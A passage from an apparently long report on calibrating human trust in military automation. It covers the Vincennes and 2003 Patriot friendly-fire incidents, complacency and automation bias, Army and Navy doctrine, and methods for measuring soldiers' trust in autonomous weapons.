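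The crew of another ship, the USS Sides, saw the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. The ship's captain judged the aircraft no threat, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular pilgrim flight. The Sides was not in the gunboat battle, which suggests that the pressure aboard the Vincennes mattered. But the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, so the ship's captain also had less to fear from being wrong.

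### Stress or a poor display?

Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy why the operator had reported a descent when his screen showed a climb. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort or reject information that doesn't fit. The operator was convinced he was watching an F-14 attack, and an F-14 attacking a ship would descend.

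*Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, puts more of the blame on the equipment. Aegis showed an aircraft's current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare two readings in his head or on paper while the ship was fighting. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a display of the rate of change. The large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show live altitude.

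The size of the reported descent suggests that listeners may have mistaken range for altitude. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation before Crowe did, wrote that the operator had reported a fall of 1,000 feet per mile. If the operator read out the range in miles as 11, then 10, then 9, and people took the numbers for altitude in thousands of feet, they would have heard a descent at that rate. Fogarty considered a mix-up of this kind entirely possible. It requires only a hurried report and listeners who expected a descent, even if the operator did not distort the data.

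A third explanation concerns the track numbers that Aegis gave to aircraft. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, and the system then switched it to 4131, the number used by the Sides. *Machine Failing* describes a reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway in which 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. A crew member who asked about 4474 would have learned that it was descending. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, also explores how far confusion over track numbers could have contributed.

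Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but the reconstruction depends on somebody using the old number, 4474. His own timeline records one operator calling up 4474 about two minutes before the launch and getting an aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was at 11,900 feet, higher than the airliner was at that moment, so this reading alone would not have suggested a dive. A later reading might have, but the timeline doesn't show anybody taking one.

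Stress and poor design probably both contributed. A display that makes altitude hard to follow should lead crews to report false climbs as well as false descents, and expectation helps to explain why this crew believed the aircraft was descending. But expectation would have had less influence if an arrow on the large screen had pointed up. The government acted on both explanations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

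The crew's false beliefs about the aircraft also persisted after the emergency. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account with the investigation. Crowe had said that the aircraft was between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and diving. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty matched one of these memories to the tapes and found that the airliner was falling through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit. People who describe afterwards why they trusted or doubted a system may make the same kind of mistake.

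### Would the right altitude have saved the airliner?

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data in the ship's command system. Crist thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one item would have settled the issue, since the aircraft was approaching, had not answered repeated warnings and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet.

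Crowe is right that a climb didn't prove the aircraft harmless, but some of the other signs against it were weak. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress frequency, so an innocent aircraft could easily have stayed silent. If 95 per cent of attackers and 80 per cent of airliners in this position would ignore the warnings, silence would raise the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to only about 54. If 80 per cent of attackers but only 2 per cent of departing airliners would be descending at that point, an accurate report of a descent would then raise the chance from 54 per cent to about 98, while an accurate report of a climb would cut it to about 20.

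These percentages are invented, and Rogers had other evidence, but they illustrate why the altitude was worth checking again when there was time to check only one thing.

### Jamming and fear

Some conditions affect how likely a system is to be right. Rain, fog or jamming may degrade its sensors. A nearby coast may clutter its radar, and Crowe noted that operating close to a land-based airfield erodes several of Aegis's advantages. An operator who trusts the system less under these conditions is better calibrated.

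Fear, haste, fatigue and high stakes give an operator no evidence about how often a system errs. A radar is just as accurate when the person watching it is frightened. These pressures may still be good reasons to change reliance. An exhausted operator may do well to rely on a system that is now more accurate than she is, and an operator who could kill civilians should demand more certainty.

Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time normally and 70 per cent of the time under jamming, and that jamming is present half the time. One operator's trust matches the system's accuracy, at 95 without jamming and 70 with it. A second operator's trust is 95 when he is calm and 70 when he is afraid, and he is afraid half the time, equally often with and without jamming. Both operators' trust averages 82.5, the same as the system's average accuracy, but the second operator's trust is wrong by 25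 points half the time. If the task requires 80 per cent accuracy, he uses the system when it is jammed and he is calm, and refuses it when it is working well and he is afraid.

Jamming and fear tend to occur together in a real attack, so an operator's trust in the radar may fall when it should, but because he is afraid rather than because he has noticed the jamming. Nobody will notice this until the enemy jams the radar on a quiet day, when he might keep trusting it.

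## Why do experienced crews come to rely too much?

An operator who has watched a radar work on hundreds of quiet days has good reason to trust it, and checking it starts to feel like wasted effort. Researchers call it complacency when people monitor a system less than they should because they expect it to work.

Suppose each check takes 20 seconds and always reveals an error if there is one. If the system is wrong one time in 10, the operator finds an error, on average, for every three minutes or so of checking. If it is wrong one time in 1,000, finding an error takes about five and a half hours of checking. Most people would check the more reliable system less, and up to a point they would be right. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency, because even an operator who checks exactly as often as he should will miss some. The right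 amount of checking also depends on the stakes, and five and a half hours is well worth spending to find an error that would kill a friendly aircrew.

Success can quickly lead even people who know a system well to rely on it too much. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot shortly before its first fatal US crash, in 2016. In an email that Kahn and colleagues quote, he said he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

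Operators who only supervise also lose skill because they get less practice at doing the job, so when the automation fails they notice later and take longer to regain control. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, did not recognise the stall, and crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues blame a confusing flurry of alerts as well as the pilots' dependence on automation. Automation had made stalls so uncommon that few pilots had experienced one.

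### Steady automation in the laboratory

The classic experiment on complacency is by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993). Forty people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while automation monitored for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The automation's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two for others.

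After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures with either kind.

So in this experiment, whether the automation's reliability stayed constant mattered more than how high it was, since one of the constant levels was low. People may stay more aware that automation can fail when its reliability varies. The participants also neglected the automation only when they had something else to do, which suggests that they moved their attention to where it seemed more useful.

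In 2007, Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people monitored an automated system less well as its reliability rose. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't remove it. But the participants in the 1993 experiment met many failures in a few sessions, whereas an air-defence crew may go years without seeing a serious one. Laboratory experiments show how attention drifts over half an hour, but they are much weaker evidence of how an army's trust grows over a decade.

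### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

Patriot is the US Army's main missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crews authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode and can only veto shots in automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), which describes how the Army's view of automatic mode changed.

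Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could get in the way. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. Hawley's early studies supported the view that its software handled ambiguous cases too poorly for automatic use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the mode.

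In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. The Army was proud of the results. According to Hawley, self-congratulation turned into complacency and then into unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect. The Army later cut crews' training and assigned less experienced people to them.

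The record that produced this trust was a poor guide to what came next. Even the successes in it are disputed, though Hawley sets that dispute aside. More importantly, hitting Scuds is little evidence of whether Patriot will mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of such near misses in 1991, but nobody died in them. The war's best-known Patriot failure was a failure to shoot, which gives an army no reason to worry about shooting too readily. *Machine Failing* recounts how a timing error in the software kept a battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran.

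Hawley has a stake in this account, since it shows he was right, but the Army's own documents confirm the change he describes. Kahn and colleagues cite official guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, the reverse of the original instruction.

### Three incidents in 2003

Within about two weeks during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft and locked its radar on to a third.

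| | RAF Tornado | US Air Force F-16 | US Navy F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When (local time) | 23 March | Two days later | About a week after that |
| What Patriot did | Classified it as an anti-radiation missile | Locked its radar on to it | Reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |
| What people could check | Its reply to one type of identification signal | Patriot did not fire | Whether the track was real, before readying the launchers |
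| Time to decide | About a minute | Patriot did not fire | Very short, as for any ballistic missile |
| Deaths | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply, fired, and killed the pilot and navigator.

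The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could query only the encrypted mode, because nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The software also defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, using weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have.

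The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

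When a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16, the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, without hurting anyone. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) quotes a pilot who was relieved afterwards that there was "one radar they can't target us with any more". Aircrews had evidently lost trust in Patriot faster than the Army had.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired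 by itself. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found an F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight and doubts that the launch crew even knew they had hit an F/A-18.

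### Was it complacency?

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado checked the track first, so they were not complacent in the sense of the 1993 experiment. They queried the aircraft and heard nothing, but Patriot's software had already counted the missing IFF reply as a reason to classify the track as a missile, so their check added almost nothing.

Accepting that conclusion without better evidence looks more like automation bias, the term Kahn and colleagues use. They also note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot. Requiring human approval gives little protection if operators have learned to accept whatever the system recommends.

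The crews also had warning signs. Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, described operators who saw false missiles on their screens and wondered whether they were real. These operators had some doubts about the system but no way to act on them within a minute.

Experience could also mislead crews because Patriot shoots down so few of the friendly aircraft that fly. Hawley counts 11 targets that Patriot fired at, two of which were friendly aircraft. (*Machine Failing* counts three incidents in 12 engagements because it includes the F-16.) Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the other nine appear to have been successful interceptions. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the war's first 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000.

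| How to count the errors | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft shot down, per sortie | 0.005% |
| Friendly aircraft shot down, per target engaged | 18% |

Both rates describe the same two mistakes. A crew that watches friendly aircraft cross its screen all day without trouble learns about the first rate, but the second matters when the screen shows an incoming missile. The second rate is much higher because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the alarms. The true share was probably higher still, since crews did not fire at every false track. None of the nine successes tested the category that led to the Tornado's loss, because all nine targets were ballistic missiles.

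### Trust that crews inherit

The 2003 Iraq war began twelve years after the Gulf War, and Hawley says that Patriot operators don't stay in the job long enough to become really proficient. Few of those on duty in 2003 can therefore have fought the Scuds themselves. Their trust in automatic mode came from the Army's experience in the earlier war rather than from their own successes.

In terms of the three layers, the lesson some people drew from using the system (dynamic learned trust) was taught to their successors before they used it (initial learned trust). An army can pass on trust through a default setting, a drill or a rule about who may fire. This kind of trust is hard to correct. A gunner who sees a false track may trust the system less next time, but the manual stays the same unless someone reports the event and someone else revises the text. The reasons can also get lost, since a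 recruit who reads that automatic mode is the default does not learn that the case for it was based on Scud missiles.

Training reinforced the lesson, because a crew could pass without ever having to decide that the computer was wrong. Hawley says that training aimed to get crews certified for duty and tested whether they could carry out set procedures. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whichever mode it is in.

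Institutions can also withdraw trust suddenly. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews had to stop relying on their batteries immediately, even if they trusted them as much as before. Patriot did not fire again in that war, and the Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

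### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The Navy's Aegis can also fire without human approval, but the Navy taught its crews a different attitude. Kahn and colleagues compare the two services to show how organisations shape automation bias, and Montgomery, a Navy officer, adds detail about practice aboard ship.

| | Army, Patriot (before 2003) | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Automatic engagement | A person must approve each shot; a keyed switch can disable the launchers |
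| Doctrine | React quickly and trust the system | The decision to kill belongs to the commanding officer |
| Training | Drills in set procedures | Warnings that equipment such as IFF may be faulty |
| Certification and staffing | Set drills qualified crews for duty; operators were often junior | Several qualified sailors help to identify each track, and can do so manually |
| Setting the rules | Broad threat criteria programmed into the computer | Crews write rules for the threats in their region |

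A 1991 Navy manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues calls training in combat systems "a never-ending process". The manual also says that if time is short and an aircraft doesn't give the right IFF reply, the crew must assume it is an enemy. On that point, Navy sailors would have had no advantage over the crew that shot down the Tornado.

Montgomery reports that Aegis operators don't trust the system enough to let it fire unprompted. They know that weather and coastlines can make radars show objects that aren't there, and they don't fully understand how the rules they write interact. Writing the rules gives them some knowledge of how the system works, but apparently not enough to predict what it will do.

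The comparison is useful, but some of what looks like a difference in culture may be a sensible response to different equipment and different work. Kahn and colleagues say the two systems function very similarly. Yet Aegis crews can switch on separate automatic functions for querying aircraft, identifying them, removing clutter from the screen and firing, whereas Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence it. The missions also differ. Patriot crews expected ballistic missiles, while Aegis ships face a wide range of threats in peacetime waters where a mistaken shot could start a war.

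The comparison also doesn't show that the Navy's caution is safer. A captain made the decision on the Vincennes, and far more people died than in the Patriot incidents. One disaster in the Navy and a cluster in the Army can't settle which service has the lower risk. Montgomery thinks the Navy is now too cautious. She imagines a ship in the South China Sea whose crew has under five seconds to react to supersonic missiles while the launchers are switched off. If she is right, Navy crews have inherited too little trust from long years in which they seldom needed the automatic mode.

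### Ding's case against the software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that accounts like these begin too late, because contractors and procurement officials make most of the decisions that affect safety before a crew sits down at a console. The US military has usually bought software by a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements first and operators try the product near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding says this process leads to accidents because it produces confusing displays, leaves some faults undiscovered, and leaves known faults unrepaired.

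The third applies best to Patriot. Training exercises had exposed its trouble with IFF, and operational tests had shown that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, was "puzzled" that nobody had produced a robust fix. Ding attributes this to the process Raytheon, the main contractor, had used to upgrade the system since the 1980s, which left little room for such corrections. The Army's own study of the incidents set out to examine operators' vigilance but ended by warning against blaming them too much. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better with so little time and information.

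Advocates of stricter testing have taken up similar views. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls brittle and opaque systems "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and says that conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot's history supports the claim about design better than the claim about oversight, because the Army and Air Force took only days to change how much oversight Patriot got. They moved launchers to standby and then took away the batteries' authority to fire.

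Ding's argument explains why the false tracks appeared, but it is weaker on why people fired at them. The Army could have taught crews that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which required no software change, but it didn't. The missing codes and communications equipment were failures of planning and supply. The British board also thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, which conflicts with Ding's doubts about what a better crew could have done, although a crew that waits when the missile is real may die.

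Contractors built Aegis by the waterfall method too, as Ding says, so procurement may help explain why both systems had accidents. But it can't explain why one service taught its crews to trust the machine and the other taught its crews to doubt it.

His choice of cases also limits what he can show. Three are accidents involving software built by the waterfall method. The fourth is a success. Its software scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and its developers revised it continually with users. He includes no waterfall system that ran safely for decades, and scheduling flights is a very different task from identifying missiles.

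### What would separate the two explanations?

Ding proposes looking for accidents caused by a known fault that came from the development process and that training could not have addressed. The Tornado case only partly fits, because the fault was known but training might have helped. Showing that better software would have prevented an accident isn't enough, because better-prepared operators might also have prevented it, and then both explanations are true.

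A better test would keep the software the same and change the crew. The Army could use a simulator to replay recorded tracks from 2003, some of real missiles and some false, to two groups of crews, one trained to trust Patriot and the other trained to doubt it. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, each crew sees 100 real missiles and 100 false tracks.

| Crew | Shots at real missiles | Shots at false tracks |
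|---|---|---|
| Trained to trust | 98 | 90 |
| Trained to doubt, if the screen offers useful clues | 94 | 25 |
| Trained to doubt, if it doesn't | 60 | 55 |

In the second row, doubt makes the crew better at telling the tracks apart, so misplaced trust was a large part of the problem. In the third, doubt makes the crew fire less at everything. Such a crew cannot tell the tracks apart however sceptical it is, and Ding would be right that the fault lies in what the designers gave the crew to work with.

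Records from ordinary service would also help distinguish complacency from problems with the software. If complacency builds with success, a crew should query the system less often as uneventful months pass, even though the software stays the same, and more often after a false alarm. If the software is mainly to blame, mistakes should cluster around particular versions and kinds of track, whoever is on duty.

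The years since 2003 can't provide this evidence on their own, because the authorities changed the software, the training and the firing rules at the same time. Hawley reported in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. Both explanations predict this, because a crew that has practised only the script won't know when to doubt the machine, and software designed around the script will make mistakes when events depart from it.

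## How can trust be measured and corrected?

To check whether a crew trusts its system too much, an army needs a way to measure that trust. Researchers mostly use questionnaires, records of what people do, and physiological signals.

| Measure | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rating agreement with "I can trust the system" | What the person would actually do |
| Behaviour | Accepting, checking or overriding a recommendation | Why the person did it |
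| Physiological signals | Brain activity, facial expression | Whether the system caused the reaction |

### Questionnaires

Jiun-Yin Jian and three colleagues published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate how much they agree with 12 statements about a system, for example that it is dependable or deceptive, or that they are wary of it. The statements are general enough that *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation* (2026) could use them for devices that help people find their way.

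Some of the statements are poorly suited to weapons. One in the original is that the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome. Researchers count agreement as distrust, but a soldier should agree if the weapon works. If researchers use a scale from 1 to 7, reverse the scores for negative statements and average all 12, a soldier who answers 7 to this statement instead of 1 lowers the weapon's score by half a point. A crew will also agree more with "I am familiar with the system" after a month's training, which will raise the system's score even if the crew trusts it no more than before.

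The Trust of Automated Systems Test, which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, has nine statements, some about how well the system performs and others about how well the person understands it. Separating the two is useful because a soldier may see that a system works without knowing when it will fail. But people rate their own understanding, so someone who misunderstands the system can still score highly.

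Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, considered both questionnaires too general for weapons in battle. They added that researchers had validated such scales mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience.

Scales also differ in what they measure as trust. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used one on which people rate what percentage of the time a robot was reliable, and another on which they rate feelings, such as unease at the way it moved. A soldier who knows that an armed robot is right 95 per cent of the time but feels uneasy when it walks behind him would score high on the first scale and low on the second. Both scales may miss changes in trust from one moment to the next.

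Many researchers write their own questions instead of using validated scales, which makes results hard to compare. In the robot studies covered by *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), about a quarter used custom questions and about a fifth used validated scales. Newer instruments may help. In *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) object that researchers have usually studied trust in automation in a single context, with a person supervising a machine and trust running only one way. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) also questions whether surveys designed to measure trust in people or in automation suit teams that contain both.

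### Accepting, checking and overriding

How people behave is better evidence of reliance than what they say. *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system* (Barth, 2026) describes an Army experiment in which soldiers tried eight controllers for remotely driven vehicles in a simulator. Some preferred one type but performed better with another. Dominic Cheng, one of the laboratory's psychologists, concluded that asking soldiers what they like isn't enough.

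Accepting a recommendation is an imperfect measure of trust, because an operator may be in a hurry, may be following orders, or may have already reached the same conclusion herself. The experiment with West Point cadets addressed the last possibility by recording each cadet's answer before the advice arrived, so that researchers could look only at cases where the advice contradicted that answer.

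Records of accepted and rejected advice also leave out some errors. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. If a system flags 100 objects and misses five attackers, its log contains 100 decisions to accept or override, none of which concern the five attackers. To measure errors of omission, researchers have to know what was really there, which is much easier in a simulator than in a war.

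Checking may be the most useful behaviour to record over time, because a decline can reveal complacency early, whereas overrides are rare when a system is usually right. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommend that armed forces monitor operators as well as the AI. They cite the cameras some carmakers use to see whether drivers are watching the road, but accept that video won't suit every military task.

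### Signals from the body

One clear advantage of physiological measures is that taking them doesn't interrupt the operator. Konaev and colleagues mention studies that tracked changes in anxiety and vigilance using electroencephalography, which records electrical activity in the brain. Others used facial expressions to estimate trust in automated vehicles.

These signals are hard to interpret in combat. A gunner's anxiety may come from the enemy, from the system or from the officer standing behind her. Researchers can train a model to predict trust from several signals, but they need another measure of trust to train it on. If that measure is a questionnaire, the model will at best reproduce the questionnaire's answers, including their errors.

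Researchers therefore tend to combine measures. An experiment described in the U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* used a simulator in which a crew and a robotic vehicle did a gunnery task. The researchers recorded participants' opinions, behaviour, performance, communication and physiological responses to find out which might serve as measures of trust. In *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness*, Richardson, Kintz and colleagues (2025) aim for models that work in real time and for any operator. Estimating workload alongside trust makes sense because a busy operator and a distrustful one may show similar signs.

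### Why a high score isn't good calibration

Measuring a person's trust isn't enough to tell whether it is well calibrated, because calibration also depends on the system. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) proposes ranges for interpreting scores on a questionnaire about people's propensity to trust technology. Researchers can use such ranges to help recognise an unusually trusting person, but not to judge whether a particular weapon deserves that trust.

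Counting how often people follow a system's advice is not much help either. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have used this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are different concepts. It describes trust as appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The usual test is to make the system better or worse and see whether reliance changes. Army aviators in the study by Ranes and colleagues failed this test, since they used automation about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable.

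A more direct method is to compare people's trust in each result with whether that result was correct. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI assistants for everyday tasks, asked people whether they trusted each result. It counted their trust as calibrated when they trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. The table applies this method to the four hypothetical operators from the first chapter, who each saw 90 correct identifications and 10 wrong ones.

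| Operator | Reported trust | Correct decisions | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepts everything | 100 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| B, rejects 40 at random | 60 | 58% | 60% | 40% |
| C, rejects 12 with good judgement | 88 | 94% | 96% | 80% |
| D, rejects 12 at random | 88 | 80% | 88% | 10% |

The share of correct decisions distinguishes C from D, who reported the same trust. But A also scores 90 per cent without showing any judgement, because the system is usually right. The last two columns measure judgement better. If someone rejects advice at random, her percentages in those columns will add up to 100 on average, however much she trusts the system. C's add up to 176, so C must have some idea of when the system errs.

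### 114 soldiers and three broken drones

The US Department of Defense and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. According to the university's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, no established standards existed for measuring calibrated trust in AI.

Some of the Center's work concerns the systems more than their operators. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026) describes the Center's April 2025 guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. The guidebook covers both the weapons' trustworthiness and operators' trust in them. Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues (2025) advise developers on preparing data in *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI*. Better data may make a weapon more trustworthy, but its operators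 won't necessarily notice.

Mezzacappa's team, at an Army laboratory in New Jersey, was responsible for measuring soldiers' trust in lethal systems for the Center. The team collected data from 114 soldiers, mainly infantry, at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they rated their trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
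| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled drones, watched live fire and heard why failures happened | After each of four demonstrations |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a lethal drone and an armed four-legged robot | After use |
| Mock battles | 18 | Trained with new systems and used them over three weeks | Before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
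| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18) or trained with an armed robot (6) | Before and after training, then after use |

The ratings from before training are especially valuable, because the Fort Carson trial had none.

At the live-fire event, the researchers divided the soldiers who used drones into three groups, whose drones succeeded to different degrees. Comparing the groups could have shown how success and failure affect trust in a real machine, but the event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it aligned its sights and completed a round of practice.

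Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones an important data point about trust, and it probably is, but it also makes the comparison harder to interpret. A soldier who gives a broken drone a low rating may be judging its sturdiness and have no opinion about its autonomy. The soldiers also learned nothing from these failures about whether the drone would attack the wrong person.

### What did the Army's questionnaire measure?

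The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire with help from an experienced officer and sergeant at West Point. Soldiers compared the AI with a "battle buddy" in tasks such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. They answered some questions with a rating from 1 to 5, some with true or false, and others with a short written answer.

To find out what the questions measured, the researchers used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They found four factors in the data from the mock battles, the engineering event and the virtual environment:

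- whether the device follows the mission plan and functions properly
- whether it is negligent or dangerous
- how it compares with a soldier
- a set of positive questions about trust, which were negatively related to their factor

Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and blamed questions that were confusing or asked two things at once. The negative relationship may be less odd than it sounds, because a factor's direction is arbitrary. If every question in the group has a negative sign, reversing all the signs gives an ordinary trust factor. It would be more worrying if soldiers who said they trusted the device also rated it as more dangerous.

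The sample was also small for a stable analysis of a long questionnaire, with 67 soldiers across the three events. Mezzacappa's slides from March 2025 list only the first two factors. If a new sample produced different groupings, scores from the two versions wouldn't be comparable, and an apparent change in trust over time might only reflect the different questionnaire.

Mezzacappa and colleagues published no trust scores with this account and said the analysis was continuing. In May 2026, Barth wrote that the Army would use the laboratory's data in discussions about future autonomy, again without giving results. The programme has shown how to collect repeated ratings from soldiers using lethal systems, but its published accounts don't show whether those ratings rose or fell.

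### Telling operators how reliable a system is

The simplest remedy for poorly calibrated trust is to tell people how often the system is right. Some of the best military evidence that this works comes from Canadian experiments on a rifle-mounted aid for identifying friendly soldiers. The aid sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had to interpret a similar lack of reply.

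*Combat Identification* (Bryant, 2009; 15au) summarises these experiments, which used a simulated version of the aid. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used signal detection theory to tell over-reliance from under-reliance. The theory separates how well people distinguish enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how ready they are to shoot (response bias). If researchers know the share of enemies and how serious each type of error is, they can calculate the best response bias and compare it with what people do.

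In an invented example, a soldier meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and considers shooting a friend ten times as bad as sparing an enemy.

| | 80% of friends' transponders reply | 50% reply |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies who are silent | 50 | 50 |
| Friends who are silent | 10 | 25 |
| Chance that a silent figure is an enemy | 83% | 67% |
| Further evidence needed before shooting | Twice as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend | Five times as likely |

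With the poorer transponders, soldiers rely too much on silence if they shoot at a silent figure when the evidence is only twice as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. They rely on it too little if they have the better transponders and still wait for evidence that is five times as likely to come from an enemy.

In the first experiment, people who believed that the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. Belief and reliance were less closely related, which Bryant takes as a sign that belief affects reliance through trust. Such a chain would produce this pattern, because if belief and trust have a correlation of 0.6, trust and reliance do too, and nothing else connects belief with reliance, the correlation between belief and reliance is only 0.36. However, correlations can't show whether belief, trust or reliance came first.

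Participants struggled to work out the aid's reliability themselves. When the researchers told them its true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers controlled who received the information.

A second experiment varied how people activated the aid and the form of its signal. These features affected trust but generally not reliance, so a questionnaire alone would have made them seem more important than they were.

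Heather Neyedli and colleagues then tested ways of displaying the aid's reliability. A graphic that faded as reliability fell helped people distinguish friends from enemies better. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined its identification with its reliability than when the two appeared separately, presumably because they didn't have to look in two places and combine the information themselves.

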